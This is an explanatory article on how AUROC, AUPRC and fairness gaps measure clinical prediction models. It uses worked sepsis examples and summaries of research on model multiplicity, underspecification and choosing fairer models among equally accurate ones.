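# AUROC, AUPRC and group error gaps in clinical prediction models

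## What do AUROC, AUPRC and a fairness gap each measure?

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a condition now or will develop it within a stated period. QRISK3, for instance, estimates a person's future risk of cardiovascular disease. Some models are regression equations with a few inputs, and others are neural networks that take an X-ray or a whole health record.

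Researchers usually summarise a clinical prediction model's performance using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Studies that compare patient groups, such as races, sexes or age bands, often also report a "fairness gap", the difference between groups in some measure of performance. Good AUROC and AUPRC values don't guarantee a small fairness gap. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, notes that a model can have a high overall AUROC while the share of sick patients it misses differs sharply between groups.

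### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

The number that a model gives a patient is the risk score. To act on it, a hospital picks a threshold, and the model flags every patient whose score is at or above it. Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis model on 1,000 patients. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 100 of the patients have it, so the prevalence is 10%. At the hospital's threshold the (invented) counts are these, with "healthy" meaning only "without sepsis":

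| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Healthy | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

A table like this is called a confusion matrix, and the basic measures are calculated from its cells. Sensitivity, also called the true positive rate or recall, is the share of sick patients the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false negative rate is the share of sick patients it misses, here 20%. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients it flags, here 180 of 900, or 20%. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who are sick, here 80 of 260, or 31%.

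Precision depends on prevalence, while the other three measures can stay the same when prevalence changes. If the same model is used on a ward where only 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and its sensitivity stays at 80% and its false positive rate at 20%, it flags 16 patients with sepsis and 196 without it. Precision falls to about 8%.

Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms and more missed patients, and lowering it does the reverse. A patient whose sepsis is missed may get antibiotics hours late and die of the delay. A false alarm takes staff time and may lead to unneeded treatment, and staff who get too many learn to ignore them. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) treats a missed disease as the more harmful error in screening and triage, so it compares groups on the false negative rate.

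A
 threshold implies how many false positives a clinician will accept for each true positive. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, often at a threshold of 10%. At that threshold, they accept up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5%, which accepts up to 19, to 40%, which accepts up to 1.5. In a validation study of 894 women, ADNEX at 10% flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones.

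### AUROC and AUPRC

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC also equals the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* credits Hanley and McNeil with showing in 1982 that the area is equivalent to a standard rank statistic, the Wilcoxon U.

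Seven patients are enough to see it. From the highest score to the lowest they are:

| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | healthy | sick | sick | healthy | sick | healthy | healthy |

Three sick and four healthy patients make 12 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The model gives the sick patient the higher score in eight of them, so its AUROC is 8/12, or 0.67. A model that ranked every sick patient above every healthy one would have an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

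The precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity, again at every threshold, and AUPRC is the area under it. The usual way to compute it is to set the threshold at each sick patient's score in turn and average the precision. In the example the three precisions are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/5, which average 0.59. A result from McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, puts both areas in the same form. If *t* is the score of a randomly drawn sick patient, then

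$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t[\text{false positive rate at } t], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = \mathbb{E}_t[\text{precision at } t].$$

So each area is an average over many thresholds, most of which no hospital would choose.

Swapping the two top patients, so that the sick one leads, raises AUROC to 0.75 and AUPRC to 0.76. Swapping the healthy patient at 0.5 with the sick patient at 0.3 instead also raises AUROC to 0.75, but raises AUPRC only to 0.64. McDermott and colleagues prove that correcting any one misordered pair of neighbours adds the same amount to AUROC, whereas AUPRC gains more from corrections near the top of the ranking.

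AUPRC also has a moving floor. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, point out that random scores yield an AUPRC equal to the prevalence: 0.5 if half the patients are sick, and 0.09 if there is one sick patient for every ten healthy ones. An AUPRC of 0.40 would be well above chance on the sepsis ward and below chance in the ADNEX study, where 49% of the women had cancer. (ADNEX scored 0.89 there, with an AUROC of 0.91.)

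Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend the precision-recall plot for rare conditions, because most flagged patients can be healthy even when the false positive rate is low. Van Calster and colleagues reply that AUROC measures ranking at any prevalence, while AUPRC has no clear interpretation and does not directly account for healthy patients who were correctly left unflagged. Saito and Rehmsmeier's worry seems sound, but precision at the threshold in use addresses it more directly than the area under either curve.

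### Calibration

AUROC and AUPRC depend only on the order of the scores. Calibration measures whether the predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 20% and 20 of them are sick, it is well calibrated at that score. If 35 are sick, it underestimates their risk. ADNEX also underestimated risk in the validation study, where 23% more women had malignant tumours than it predicted.

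A model can rank patients well and still be useless at its decision threshold. Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. AUROC and AUPRC stay the same because the order of the women doesn't change. But no probability can exceed 1%, so a 10% threshold would flag nobody.

### Equalized odds, equal opportunity and the fairness gap

Now split the 1,000 sepsis patients into two groups of 500, each with 50 sick patients, and keep one threshold for everyone. The totals in the confusion matrix are compatible with this:

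| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 45 of 50 (90%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 points |
| False positive rate | 135 of 450 (30%) | 45 of 450 (10%) | 20 points |
| Precision | 45 of 180 (25%) | 35 of 80 (44%) | 19 points |

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the two criteria that most studies apply to such a table. Equalized odds requires that the groups have the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate, so that the model's decision is independent of group once the true outcome is known. Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only the same sensitivity. Hardt and colleagues had lending in mind, where the positive outcome is repaying a loan. In a clinic it is having the disease, so equal opportunity means that sick patients in every group have the same chance of being flagged. The sepsis model fails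 both criteria because its sensitivity differs between groups.

They proposed these criteria as an alternative to demographic parity, which requires a model to flag the same share of each group. They objected that a perfect predictor violates demographic parity whenever the groups differ in prevalence, although it always satisfies equalized odds.

A fairness gap expresses such a criterion as a number, usually the highest group value minus the lowest, but the term does not specify which value to compare. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 42 articles and found 63 distinct fairness metrics (*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, 2026). Some, such as a comparison of AUROC, use the predicted probabilities directly, while others, including any comparison of sensitivity, require a threshold first.

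Chest X-ray papers alone use most of the different definitions of a fairness gap. *CheXclusion* (2020) uses differences in sensitivity, subtracting the male value from the female value for sex, and the median group's value from each group's value when there are more than two groups. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) uses the difference in false positive rate in one analysis and in false negative rate in another. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the lowest group AUROC from the highest. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) uses the difference in AUPRC.

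Moroianu and colleagues also report an "underdiagnosis gap", which is separate from the fairness gap. It is the difference between groups in the false positive rate for the label "No Finding". A false positive here is a patient with disease whom the model labels as having no finding, so the gap compares how often the model misses disease in each group. Their new training method shrank the fairness gap by 16.0% on average and the underdiagnosis gap by 19.3%.

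Studies also calculate gaps differently. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), on treatment for opioid use disorder, compares groups by ratios, where 1 means parity. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives the sepsis model a ratio of 0.78 for sensitivity and 0.33 for the false positive rate, although both differences are 20 percentage points. *FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of retinal imaging models, defines the equalized odds gap as the larger of the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate. In some of its analyses, the "fairness gap" is the average of that number and the gaps in accuracy and AUROC. McDermott and colleagues subtract the value for the lower-prevalence group from the value for the higher-prevalence group and keep the sign. Most other definitions drop the sign, so they don't show which group does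 worse.

These choices can change which group difference looks largest. In *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026), the widest AUROC gap is between insurance types (0.030), while the widest false negative gap is between races and ethnicities (0.034), where the AUROC gap is 0.011. All of these gaps are small. In *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026), the model with the smallest AUROC gap on one set of skin images did not have the smallest demographic parity gap.

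The gap between the best and worst groups is above zero even when a model serves all groups equally well, because each group's value comes from a finite sample, as Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. A gap in AUPRC also depends on how common the outcome is in each group, because random scores give an AUPRC about equal to the outcome's prevalence. *Predicting first-episode homelessness among US Veterans using longitudinal EHR data* (2026) reports the highest group AUPRC minus the lowest. If an outcome affects 10% of one group and 2% of another, even random scores produce a gap of about 0.08 on this measure.

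### Equal AUROC across models and across groups

"The AUROCs are the same" can mean either that two models have the same AUROC when each is computed on all patients together, or that one model has the same AUROC in two groups of patients. In the second case, each group's AUROC is computed only on pairs of patients within that group. Matos and colleagues call this second comparison AUROC parity.

Overall AUROC and the AUROC gap between groups don't determine each other. Two sepsis models could both have an overall AUROC of 0.88 while one scores 0.90 within each group and the other scores 0.93 in group A and 0.83 in group B. A poor model and an excellent one can both have no gap, if the first scores 0.65 in each group and the second scores 0.95 in each. The overall AUROC is not an average of the group AUROCs, because it also includes pairs with one patient from each group. These make up half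 of the 90,000 pairs of a sick and a healthy patient in the sepsis example.

Neither claim involves a threshold, but clinicians use one to decide whom to treat. If the scores of the sick and of the healthy patients in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the counts in the sepsis table correspond to an AUROC of 0.90 in both groups. The AUPRCs are also equal, since the prevalence is the same. The groups differ because group A's scores are all shifted higher. Lotfinia and colleagues illustrate that such a shift leaves the ranking within each group unchanged but makes the error rates differ at a shared threshold. This model misses 5 of the 50 patients with sepsis in group A and 15 of the 50 in group B, yet a fairness gap defined by AUROC or AUPRC would be zero.

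## How can models with the same AUROC make different errors in different groups?

AUROC may not reflect a gap like the sepsis model's because it averages over every possible threshold, and because moving all of a group's scores up or down doesn't change the ranking within that group. Pooling the groups doesn't reliably reveal the gap either, since a small group contributes few of the pairs counted in overall AUROC. So a developer who compares models by overall AUROC can choose one that serves a group badly without noticing.

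### Averaging over thresholds

AUROC is the average of a model's sensitivity over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, weighted equally. Half of those rates are above 0.5, where the model flags more than half of the healthy patients, and few wards could work with so many alarms. A model can have the same AUROC in two groups even if it does better in one group at high thresholds and in the other at low ones.

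Suppose a model gives healthy patients scores that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, among younger and older patients alike. Some of these scores are negative, so they aren't probabilities, but a developer could convert them to probabilities without changing their order. The scores of sick younger patients have mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1. Sick older patients vary more, perhaps because some arrive with mild disease and others arrive very ill, and their scores have mean 2.37 and standard deviation 2. AUROC is 0.856 in both age groups, but the share of sick patients the model misses depends on the threshold:

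| Threshold | False positive rate, both groups | Sick younger patients missed | Sick older patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 7% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 31% | 25% |
| 2.0 | 2% | 69% | 43% |

The AUROC is the same for both age groups, but at a threshold of 2.0 the model misses many more of the younger patients, and at 0 it misses more of the older ones. The model satisfies equalized odds only at a threshold of about 0.63, where the two ROC curves cross and both groups have a false positive rate of 26% and a false negative rate of 19%. Elsewhere on the curves, separate thresholds for the two groups could equalize either rate, but not both.

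### Shifting one group's scores

Error rates can also differ when the ROC curves are identical. Suppose group A has the same score distributions as the younger patients, with a mean of 0 for the healthy, a mean of 1.5 for the sick, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. Group B differs only in that the model scores everyone 0.5 lower, so its healthy patients average −0.5 and its sick patients 1.0.

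Within-group AUROC compares a sick and a healthy patient from the same group. In group B both have lost 0.5, so the difference between them is the same as in group A. That difference follows a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation √2, and AUROC is the probability that it is above zero. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*, then

$$\text{AUROC}_A = \text{AUROC}_B = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 0.856.$$

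The threshold stays at 1.0 for both groups, although scores in group B are lower. In group A, it is half a standard deviation below the average score of sick patients, so the model misses 31% of them. In group B, it equals their average score, so the model misses 50%. The lower scores also reduce the false positive rate, which is 7% in group B and 16% in group A.

Both groups have the same ROC curve, but the shared threshold corresponds to a different point on it for each group. Unlike in the example with younger and older patients, a separate threshold would eliminate the gaps in both error rates. If the hospital flagged group B at 0.5 instead of 1.0, both of its error rates would match those in group A.

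The shift is also a calibration error if the groups have the same prevalence. In this example, each additional point multiplies the odds of disease by e^1.5, or about 4.5. A group B patient whose score is half a point too low therefore has 2.1 times the odds of disease of a group A patient with the same score. If group B had a lower prevalence, some downward shift would be correct.

### Pooling the groups

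One might expect overall AUROC to catch the shift, because it also compares patients across groups. It does so only weakly. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, show that overall AUROC is a weighted average of within-group and cross-group AUROCs, and *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on clinical machine learning, writes out the version for two groups. Let *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> be the shares of all sick patients who belong to groups A and B, and *h*<sub>A</sub> and *h*<sub>B</sub> the shares of all healthy patients. Then

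$$\text{AUROC} = s_A h_A\,\text{AUROC}_{AA} + s_B h_B\,\text{AUROC}_{BB} + s_A h_B\,\text{AUROC}_{AB} + s_B h_A\,\text{AUROC}_{BA},$$

where the first letter gives the sick patient's group and the second the healthy patient's group. Each weight is the probability that a random pair of a sick and a healthy patient has that combination of groups, so the four weights add up to 1.

In the example, a sick patient from group A outscores a healthy patient from group B by 2.0 on average, which gives a cross-group AUROC of Φ(2.0/√2) = 0.921. A sick patient from group B outscores a healthy patient from group A by only 1.0, which gives 0.760. If the groups have equal size and prevalence, every weight is 0.25 and

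$$\text{AUROC} = 0.25\,(0.856 + 0.856 + 0.921 + 0.760) = 0.848.$$

A model without the shift would have an overall AUROC of 0.856. The shift lowers it by only 0.008 because it makes one kind of cross-group pair easier to rank and the other harder, and the two effects nearly cancel.

They matter even less when group B is small. If it makes up 10% of patients, pairs within group A have a weight of 0.81, each kind of cross-group pair has 0.09, and pairs within group B have 0.01. Overall AUROC is then 0.853. On a test set of 1,000 patients, 100 of them sick, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.04 on either side of this AUROC, so a loss of 0.003 would be easy to overlook.

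The direction of the shift doesn't affect overall AUROC at all when prevalence is equal. A model that raises group B's scores by 0.5 has the same overall AUROC as one that lowers them by 0.5:

| Group B's scores | Sick missed in A | Sick missed in B | False positive rate in B | Overall AUROC, B is half of patients | Overall AUROC, B is a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 31% | 31% | 16% | 0.856 | 0.856 |
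| 0.5 lower | 31% | 50% | 7% | 0.848 | 0.853 |
| 0.5 higher | 31% | 16% | 31% | 0.848 | 0.853 |

The last two models have exactly the same AUROC overall, within group A and within group B. At a threshold of 1.0, one misses half of the sick patients in group B and the other misses about one in six. Only their cross-group AUROCs differ, with the values 0.921 and 0.760 swapped between the two models.

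Pooling can hide a much worse failure than a shift. Suppose the model gives sick and healthy patients in group B the same distribution of scores, with mean 0.75 and standard deviation 1, so it can't tell them apart. The within-group AUROC for B falls to 0.5, and both cross-group AUROCs fall to 0.702. If B is a tenth of patients, overall AUROC is still 0.824, which a developer who saw only that number would probably consider good.

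Within-group AUROC would reveal the useless model, but it can't reveal a shift. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) warns that comparing AUROC across groups can mislead because it leaves out how sick patients in one group rank against healthy patients in the others. Kallus and Zhou found a mild case in data from the Framingham heart study. Their logistic regression for predicting heart disease over ten years had an AUROC of 0.768 both for women and for everyone else. It ranked sick non-women above healthy women 79.5% of the time, but sick women above healthy non-women only 73.7% of the time. If the scores were bell-shaped, those numbers would correspond to a shift about a quarter as large as the one in the example. Some or all of that shift may be correct if heart disease was less common among the women.

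### Why equally good models treat groups differently

The shifted models in the table are invented, but real training can also produce many models with nearly the same overall performance and different individual predictions. This is called model multiplicity. The statistician Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows that models with similar AUROCs can rely on different inputs, using seven kinds of model trained to predict loan defaults. Six had average test AUROCs between 0.789 and 0.806, and the seventh, a random forest, scored 0.757. The researchers then scrambled one input at a time in four of the models to see how much each model relied on it. Scrambling an external credit rating raised the error of boosted decision trees by 18% and that of logistic regression by 2%. Scrambling a measure of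 revolving credit use raised the error of logistic regression by 23% and had no effect on an additive risk model.

Models with the same AUROC can make different errors in different groups when they rely on different inputs. Imagine two sepsis models with the same AUROC, one of which relies mainly on lactate, a blood test, and the other on heart rate and temperature. If doctors order lactate less often for group B, and the first model takes a missing test as a sign of lower risk, it will give group B lower scores. The second model won't give group B lower scores for that reason.

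Rudin and colleagues attribute multiplicity partly to noise in the outcomes. When patients with near-identical records have different outcomes, as often happens in medical data, there is no way to tell from the data which of several models is best. A small group adds to the problem because most training methods minimise average error over all patients. If a group makes up a tenth of the data, a model can be quite wrong about it without raising the average error much, so training does little to rule such models out.

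### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that even models from the same training procedure can differ in this way. They call a procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

To look for underspecification, they trained several copies of a model that differed only in a seemingly arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, a number that sets the starting values of a network's weights, among other things. They confirmed that the copies had nearly the same standard performance, then compared them on "stress tests", such as results by patient subgroup or on images from an unfamiliar camera. If the training data had led every model to the same mistake, the copies should all fail in the same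 way, so different failures would show that the data and the training procedure did not determine which errors a model makes.

The team trained ten copies of a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs, changing only the random starting weights for the last stage of training. They measured how often each copy's top diagnosis was right for each skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from light to dark. Accuracy varied more between copies for some skin types, especially types II and IV, than overall. Some copies would have looked less fair than others on this test set.

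Smaller groups give noisier results, so some of that extra variation was bound to be chance. D'Amour and colleagues checked by shuffling the skin type labels many times and recalculating the variation:

| Skin type | Number in the test set | p-value for the variation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only the variation in type IV looks larger than expected by chance. Four independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time even if all the variation were due to chance. The researchers call the result exploratory. It is a reason to check whether group errors differ between training runs, but weak evidence that the random seed alone produces large differences.

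Their retinal imaging experiment gave a clearer result, though for cameras instead of demographic groups. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, again changing only the starting weights for the last stage. AUROC varied more between copies on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set (p = 0.007), even after the researchers allowed for the difference in sample size. Two copies had nearly identical calibration for every familiar camera but markedly different calibration for the new one. So the same score could correspond to different risks in the two copies, but only for patients photographed with the new camera. This resembles the shift that causes missed patients in group B.

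The team also examined a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using health records from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained 15 versions, with five random seeds for each of three kinds of neural network. AUPRC, adjusted for prevalence and expressed out of 100, ranged only from 34.59 to 36.61. They then altered the test records by shifting the time of day of every entry and removing blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between versions.

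In two versions that differed only in their seed, the changes pushed many predictions across each version's threshold, but mostly for different patients or at different times. The versions had evidently learned to rely to different degrees on when staff order tests and which tests they order. That reliance wasn't necessary, because in a preliminary experiment a version trained without the time of day performed just as well on the standard test. The study didn't compare demographic groups on this task, but if hospitals test some groups on a different schedule, versions with near-equal AUPRC could give those groups different error rates.

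*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) also found that medical models with statistically indistinguishable performance gave conflicting predictions for the same patients. Higher-capacity models, which can fit more complex patterns, conflicted less because they were more accurate.

In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) compared a random forest with logistic regression for predicting death in hospital among intensive care patients. The data covered more than 250,000 admissions from two collections. Adu Bonsu calculated the difference between the two models' AUROCs in each of 158 subgroups, and in nine of them the difference was distinguishable from a preset floor of 0.05. Of those nine, only the subgroup of patients with a cardiac diagnosis was large enough for adequate statistical power.

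Some of the disagreement may reflect the logistic regression being a worse model, which weakens the evidence for multiplicity. Adu Bonsu had planned to count models as equally good if their overall AUROCs were within 0.02 of the best, but the logistic regression's AUROC was 0.049 below the best. Adu Bonsu also scored each subgroup on an index that combines the two models' disagreement with the subgroup's death rate. Cardiac patients aged 80 or over had the highest score, but there were too few of them to support a firm conclusion.

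Suppose a hospital or company trains ten candidate models that resemble the three in the table of shifts, and group B makes up a tenth of patients. The candidates' true overall AUROCs are 0.853 or 0.856, so random variation in the test set will strongly affect which one scores highest. That model might miss 16%, 31% or 50% of the sick patients in group B. Choosing the model with the highest AUROC doesn't favour the worst candidate for group B, but it barely reduces the chance of picking it.

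### Choosing the fairest of the equally good models

Multiplicity also lets a developer choose the model with the smallest gap between groups from many that perform equally well, giving up little or nothing in performance. D'Amour and colleagues similarly concluded that developers can resolve underspecification by adding criteria for choosing among the near-optimal models.

Much of the research on how far this can go concerns US discrimination law in lending, housing and employment. Under that law, a company can be liable if it refuses a policy that meets its business needs equally well with less disparate impact. When the policy is a model, researchers call the alternative a "less discriminatory algorithm". They usually measure disparity as the difference between groups in the share of people selected, which is zero under demographic parity.

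Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, calculated how much disparity such a choice could remove in principle. They started from the most accurate set of yes-or-no decisions, based on each person's estimated probability of the outcome, and then changed decisions one by one. Changing a decision lowers accuracy only slightly when the probability is near 50%. If someone has a 52% chance of the outcome, predicting "no" instead of "yes" lowers the chance of being right from 52% to 48%. In a data set of 1,000 people, a hundred such changes would lower accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. Changing the decision for someone with a 95% chance lowers accuracy over 20 times as much as one of these changes. Their algorithm looked for the changes that reduced the disparity most for each unit of accuracy lost.

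On German credit data and the Heritage Health data, the algorithm eliminated the difference in selection rates while lowering accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On Adult, a standard income data set, the loss was slightly more than two points. Models drawn at random from the equally accurate set, which is roughly what a developer gets by choosing on accuracy alone, were much less fair than the fairest model. Drawing many models and keeping the fairest helped in some cases. On the credit data, if a loss of two points of accuracy were acceptable, the fairest of 40 random models would have 46% less disparity than the most accurate model.

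These results are an upper bound, because Dai and colleagues allow any combination of decisions, including ones that no real training method would produce. They also measure accuracy at a single cutoff of 50%, whereas a clinic may use 10% and also care about AUROC or calibration. Equal selection rates are often the wrong goal in medicine, because prevalence can differ between groups, but the method also works for sensitivity and the false positive rate, where it comes very close to the smallest possible gap.

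Finding a fairer model seems feasible in practice. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) proves that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally hard, but finding one that comes close is not. It also finds that accuracy and low disparity necessarily conflict only in models that are already highly accurate.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose that a developer keep retraining until the expected reduction in disparity from one more model is worth less than the cost of training it. The developer doesn't know the expected reduction, so the paper's algorithm calculates an upper bound that holds with high probability. On credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was extremely small after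 fewer than ten. These were random retrainings, so the result doesn't show that more deliberate changes, such as better data or different inputs, would stop helping as quickly.

A developer who searches this way can also choose a model whose measured gap is small partly by chance. With 50 sick patients in a group, a measured sensitivity of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The model with the smallest measured gap out of 60 will therefore tend to have a larger gap among new patients, so the developer needs fresh data to estimate that gap.

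Another drawback is that some individuals get a different decision. On the German credit data, the fairest model Dai and colleagues found with a 0.4-point loss of accuracy changed the decision for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men. Women were the smaller group, so each changed decision moved their average further, and the algorithm changed more decisions for women as a result. More of them were also already close to the cutoff.

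Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, found a related problem with methods that adjust a model to satisfy fairness criteria. They trained random forests with different seeds to predict students' performance, then adjusted each one to bring it closer to equalized odds. Before the adjustment, the forests mostly agreed about each student. Afterwards, the choice of seed made the predictions for 20% of students comparable to a coin flip, although overall accuracy and fairness looked good.

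Long and colleagues recommend averaging several models, which makes the predictions more consistent. But consistent predictions can still be unfair. D'Amour and colleagues also point out that an average of equally good models may do worse on a stress test than one carefully chosen model. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, propose correcting models wherever they disagree, using validation data to find which one is wrong. They acknowledge that this can't help where the models agree because they share a bias, so they add a step that compares each model's predictions with the outcomes of similar patients.

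Shared bias limits the whole approach, and a healthcare example shows how much it can matter. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated a hospital choosing patients for a care programme, using a partly synthetic version of real hospital records. In one setting, 1,000 patients were considered for 250 places, and the 32% who would have at least two chronic illnesses in the coming year qualified. The researchers used four methods to generate equally good models, with roughly 950 to 1,700 models per method. For each model, the 250 patients with the highest scores got the places, and about 87% of them qualified.

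The measure of discrimination was the average number of chronic illnesses among the selected Black patients divided by the average among the selected white patients. A ratio above 1 means that the selected Black patients were sicker on average. The best ratio from each method was still above 1, between 1.12 and 1.19. An ideal selection with the same share of qualified patients, which filled the places in order of illness, had a ratio of 0.86, but it used data on future illnesses that no model could have.

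The models also tended to leave out the same people. Each model left about a third of the qualified patients without a place, because there weren't enough places and some went to patients who didn't qualify. Depending on the method, between 10% and 30% of qualified patients didn't get a place under any of the models. All the equally good models gave Black patients systematically lower predictions than equally sick white patients. This is the same shift as in group B's example, but every candidate model has it, so choosing among them can't remove it. Jain and colleagues suggest looking for the cause in the data, for instance in inputs that don't capture how sick some patients are.

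## Does AUPRC reveal group differences that AUROC misses?

Many researchers prefer AUPRC to AUROC when a condition is rare, and some use it to compare patient groups. AUPRC can reveal a group difference that AUROC misses if the difference is among the patients with the highest scores. It is no better than AUROC at revealing that all of one group's scores are too low. It also tends to differ between groups with different prevalence, even if the model's error rates are the same in both.

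### Where the preference for AUPRC comes from

McDermott and colleagues searched over 1.5 million papers, first with keywords, then with language models and finally by hand. They found 424 that claim AUPRC is better than AUROC when one outcome is much rarer than the other. Of these, 167 cite no source for the claim, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make it. The most frequently cited paper is by Davis and Goadrich, on how ROC and precision-recall curves relate. They argue that the precision-recall curve can be more informative for imbalanced data, but not that the area under it is the better score.

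Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, trace the belief to Davis and Goadrich's remark that ROC curves can look too optimistic when one outcome is rare. That remark was based on the intuition, unsupported by data, that many extra false positives barely change the false positive rate when most patients are healthy.

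When few patients are sick, a model can have a low false positive rate even though most of the patients it flags are healthy. If 10 of 1,000 patients are sick and a model flags 8 of them along with 50 healthy patients, its false positive rate is only 5%, but 86% of the patients it flags are healthy. This low precision at one threshold doesn't mean the AUROC is too high, because AUROC measures how well the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones.

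This belief persists in clinical research. Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* that AUROC often overestimates performance when one outcome is much more common than the other. They studied 17,018 patients with COVID-19 in 41 Brazilian hospitals, of whom 9.5% needed dialysis. A model predicting dialysis had an AUROC of 0.928, but at a threshold of 50% its precision was 54% and its sensitivity only 37%.

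These numbers are consistent with each other. They imply a false positive rate of about 3%, so the threshold was strict and flagged only about 7% of patients. Using a 50% threshold means treating a missed patient as no worse than a false alarm, and a lower threshold would have found more of the patients who needed dialysis. Ventura and colleagues are right that AUROC alone is not enough, but AUPRC wouldn't have revealed the low sensitivity either, because it also averages over thresholds.

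### How the two measures weight errors

Recall that AUROC is 1 minus the average false positive rate at the scores of the sick patients, and AUPRC is the average precision at the same scores. Precision is 1 minus the share of flagged patients who are healthy, and Bayes' theorem expresses that share through the false positive rate. If π is the prevalence and *t* is the score of a randomly drawn sick patient, McDermott and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives

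$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{\text{share flagged}(t)}\right],$$

where FPR is the false positive rate. Both measures average the same false positive rates, but AUPRC first divides each one by the share of all patients that the model flags at that threshold. At a threshold that flags 2% of patients, this multiplies the false positive rate by 50. At one that flags half of them, it multiplies it by 2.

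The theorem holds at any prevalence, so AUPRC gives extra weight to false positives near the top of the ranking whether the condition is rare or common. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the measures should depend on which errors matter for the model's intended use, not on class imbalance.

Their Theorem 2 is the result, mentioned earlier, that correcting a misordered pair of neighbours adds the same amount to AUROC anywhere in the ranking but more to AUPRC near the top.

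The gain in AUPRC is easy to calculate. Let the healthy patient be in place *m* and the sick one in place *m* + 1, and let *k* of the top *m* + 1 patients be sick. Swapping the two raises precision at that sick patient's score from *k*/(*m* + 1) to *k*/*m* and changes it at no other sick patient's score. With *n* sick patients in total, the gain is

$$\Delta\text{AUPRC} = \frac{k}{n\,m\,(m+1)}.$$

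If half of the top 10 patients and half of the top 100 are sick, moving a sick patient from 10th to 9th place, above a healthy one, raises AUPRC 11 times as much as the same swap between 100th and 99th place.

The formula also shows that Theorem 2 is slightly too strong. Suppose a ranking has four healthy patients at the top, then four sick, one healthy and one sick. Correcting the mistake at places 4 and 5 raises AUPRC by 0.010, while correcting the one at places 9 and 10 raises it by 0.011. This can happen only where precision rises further down the list. In most useful models precision mainly falls, so the theorem is a good guide to how AUPRC behaves.

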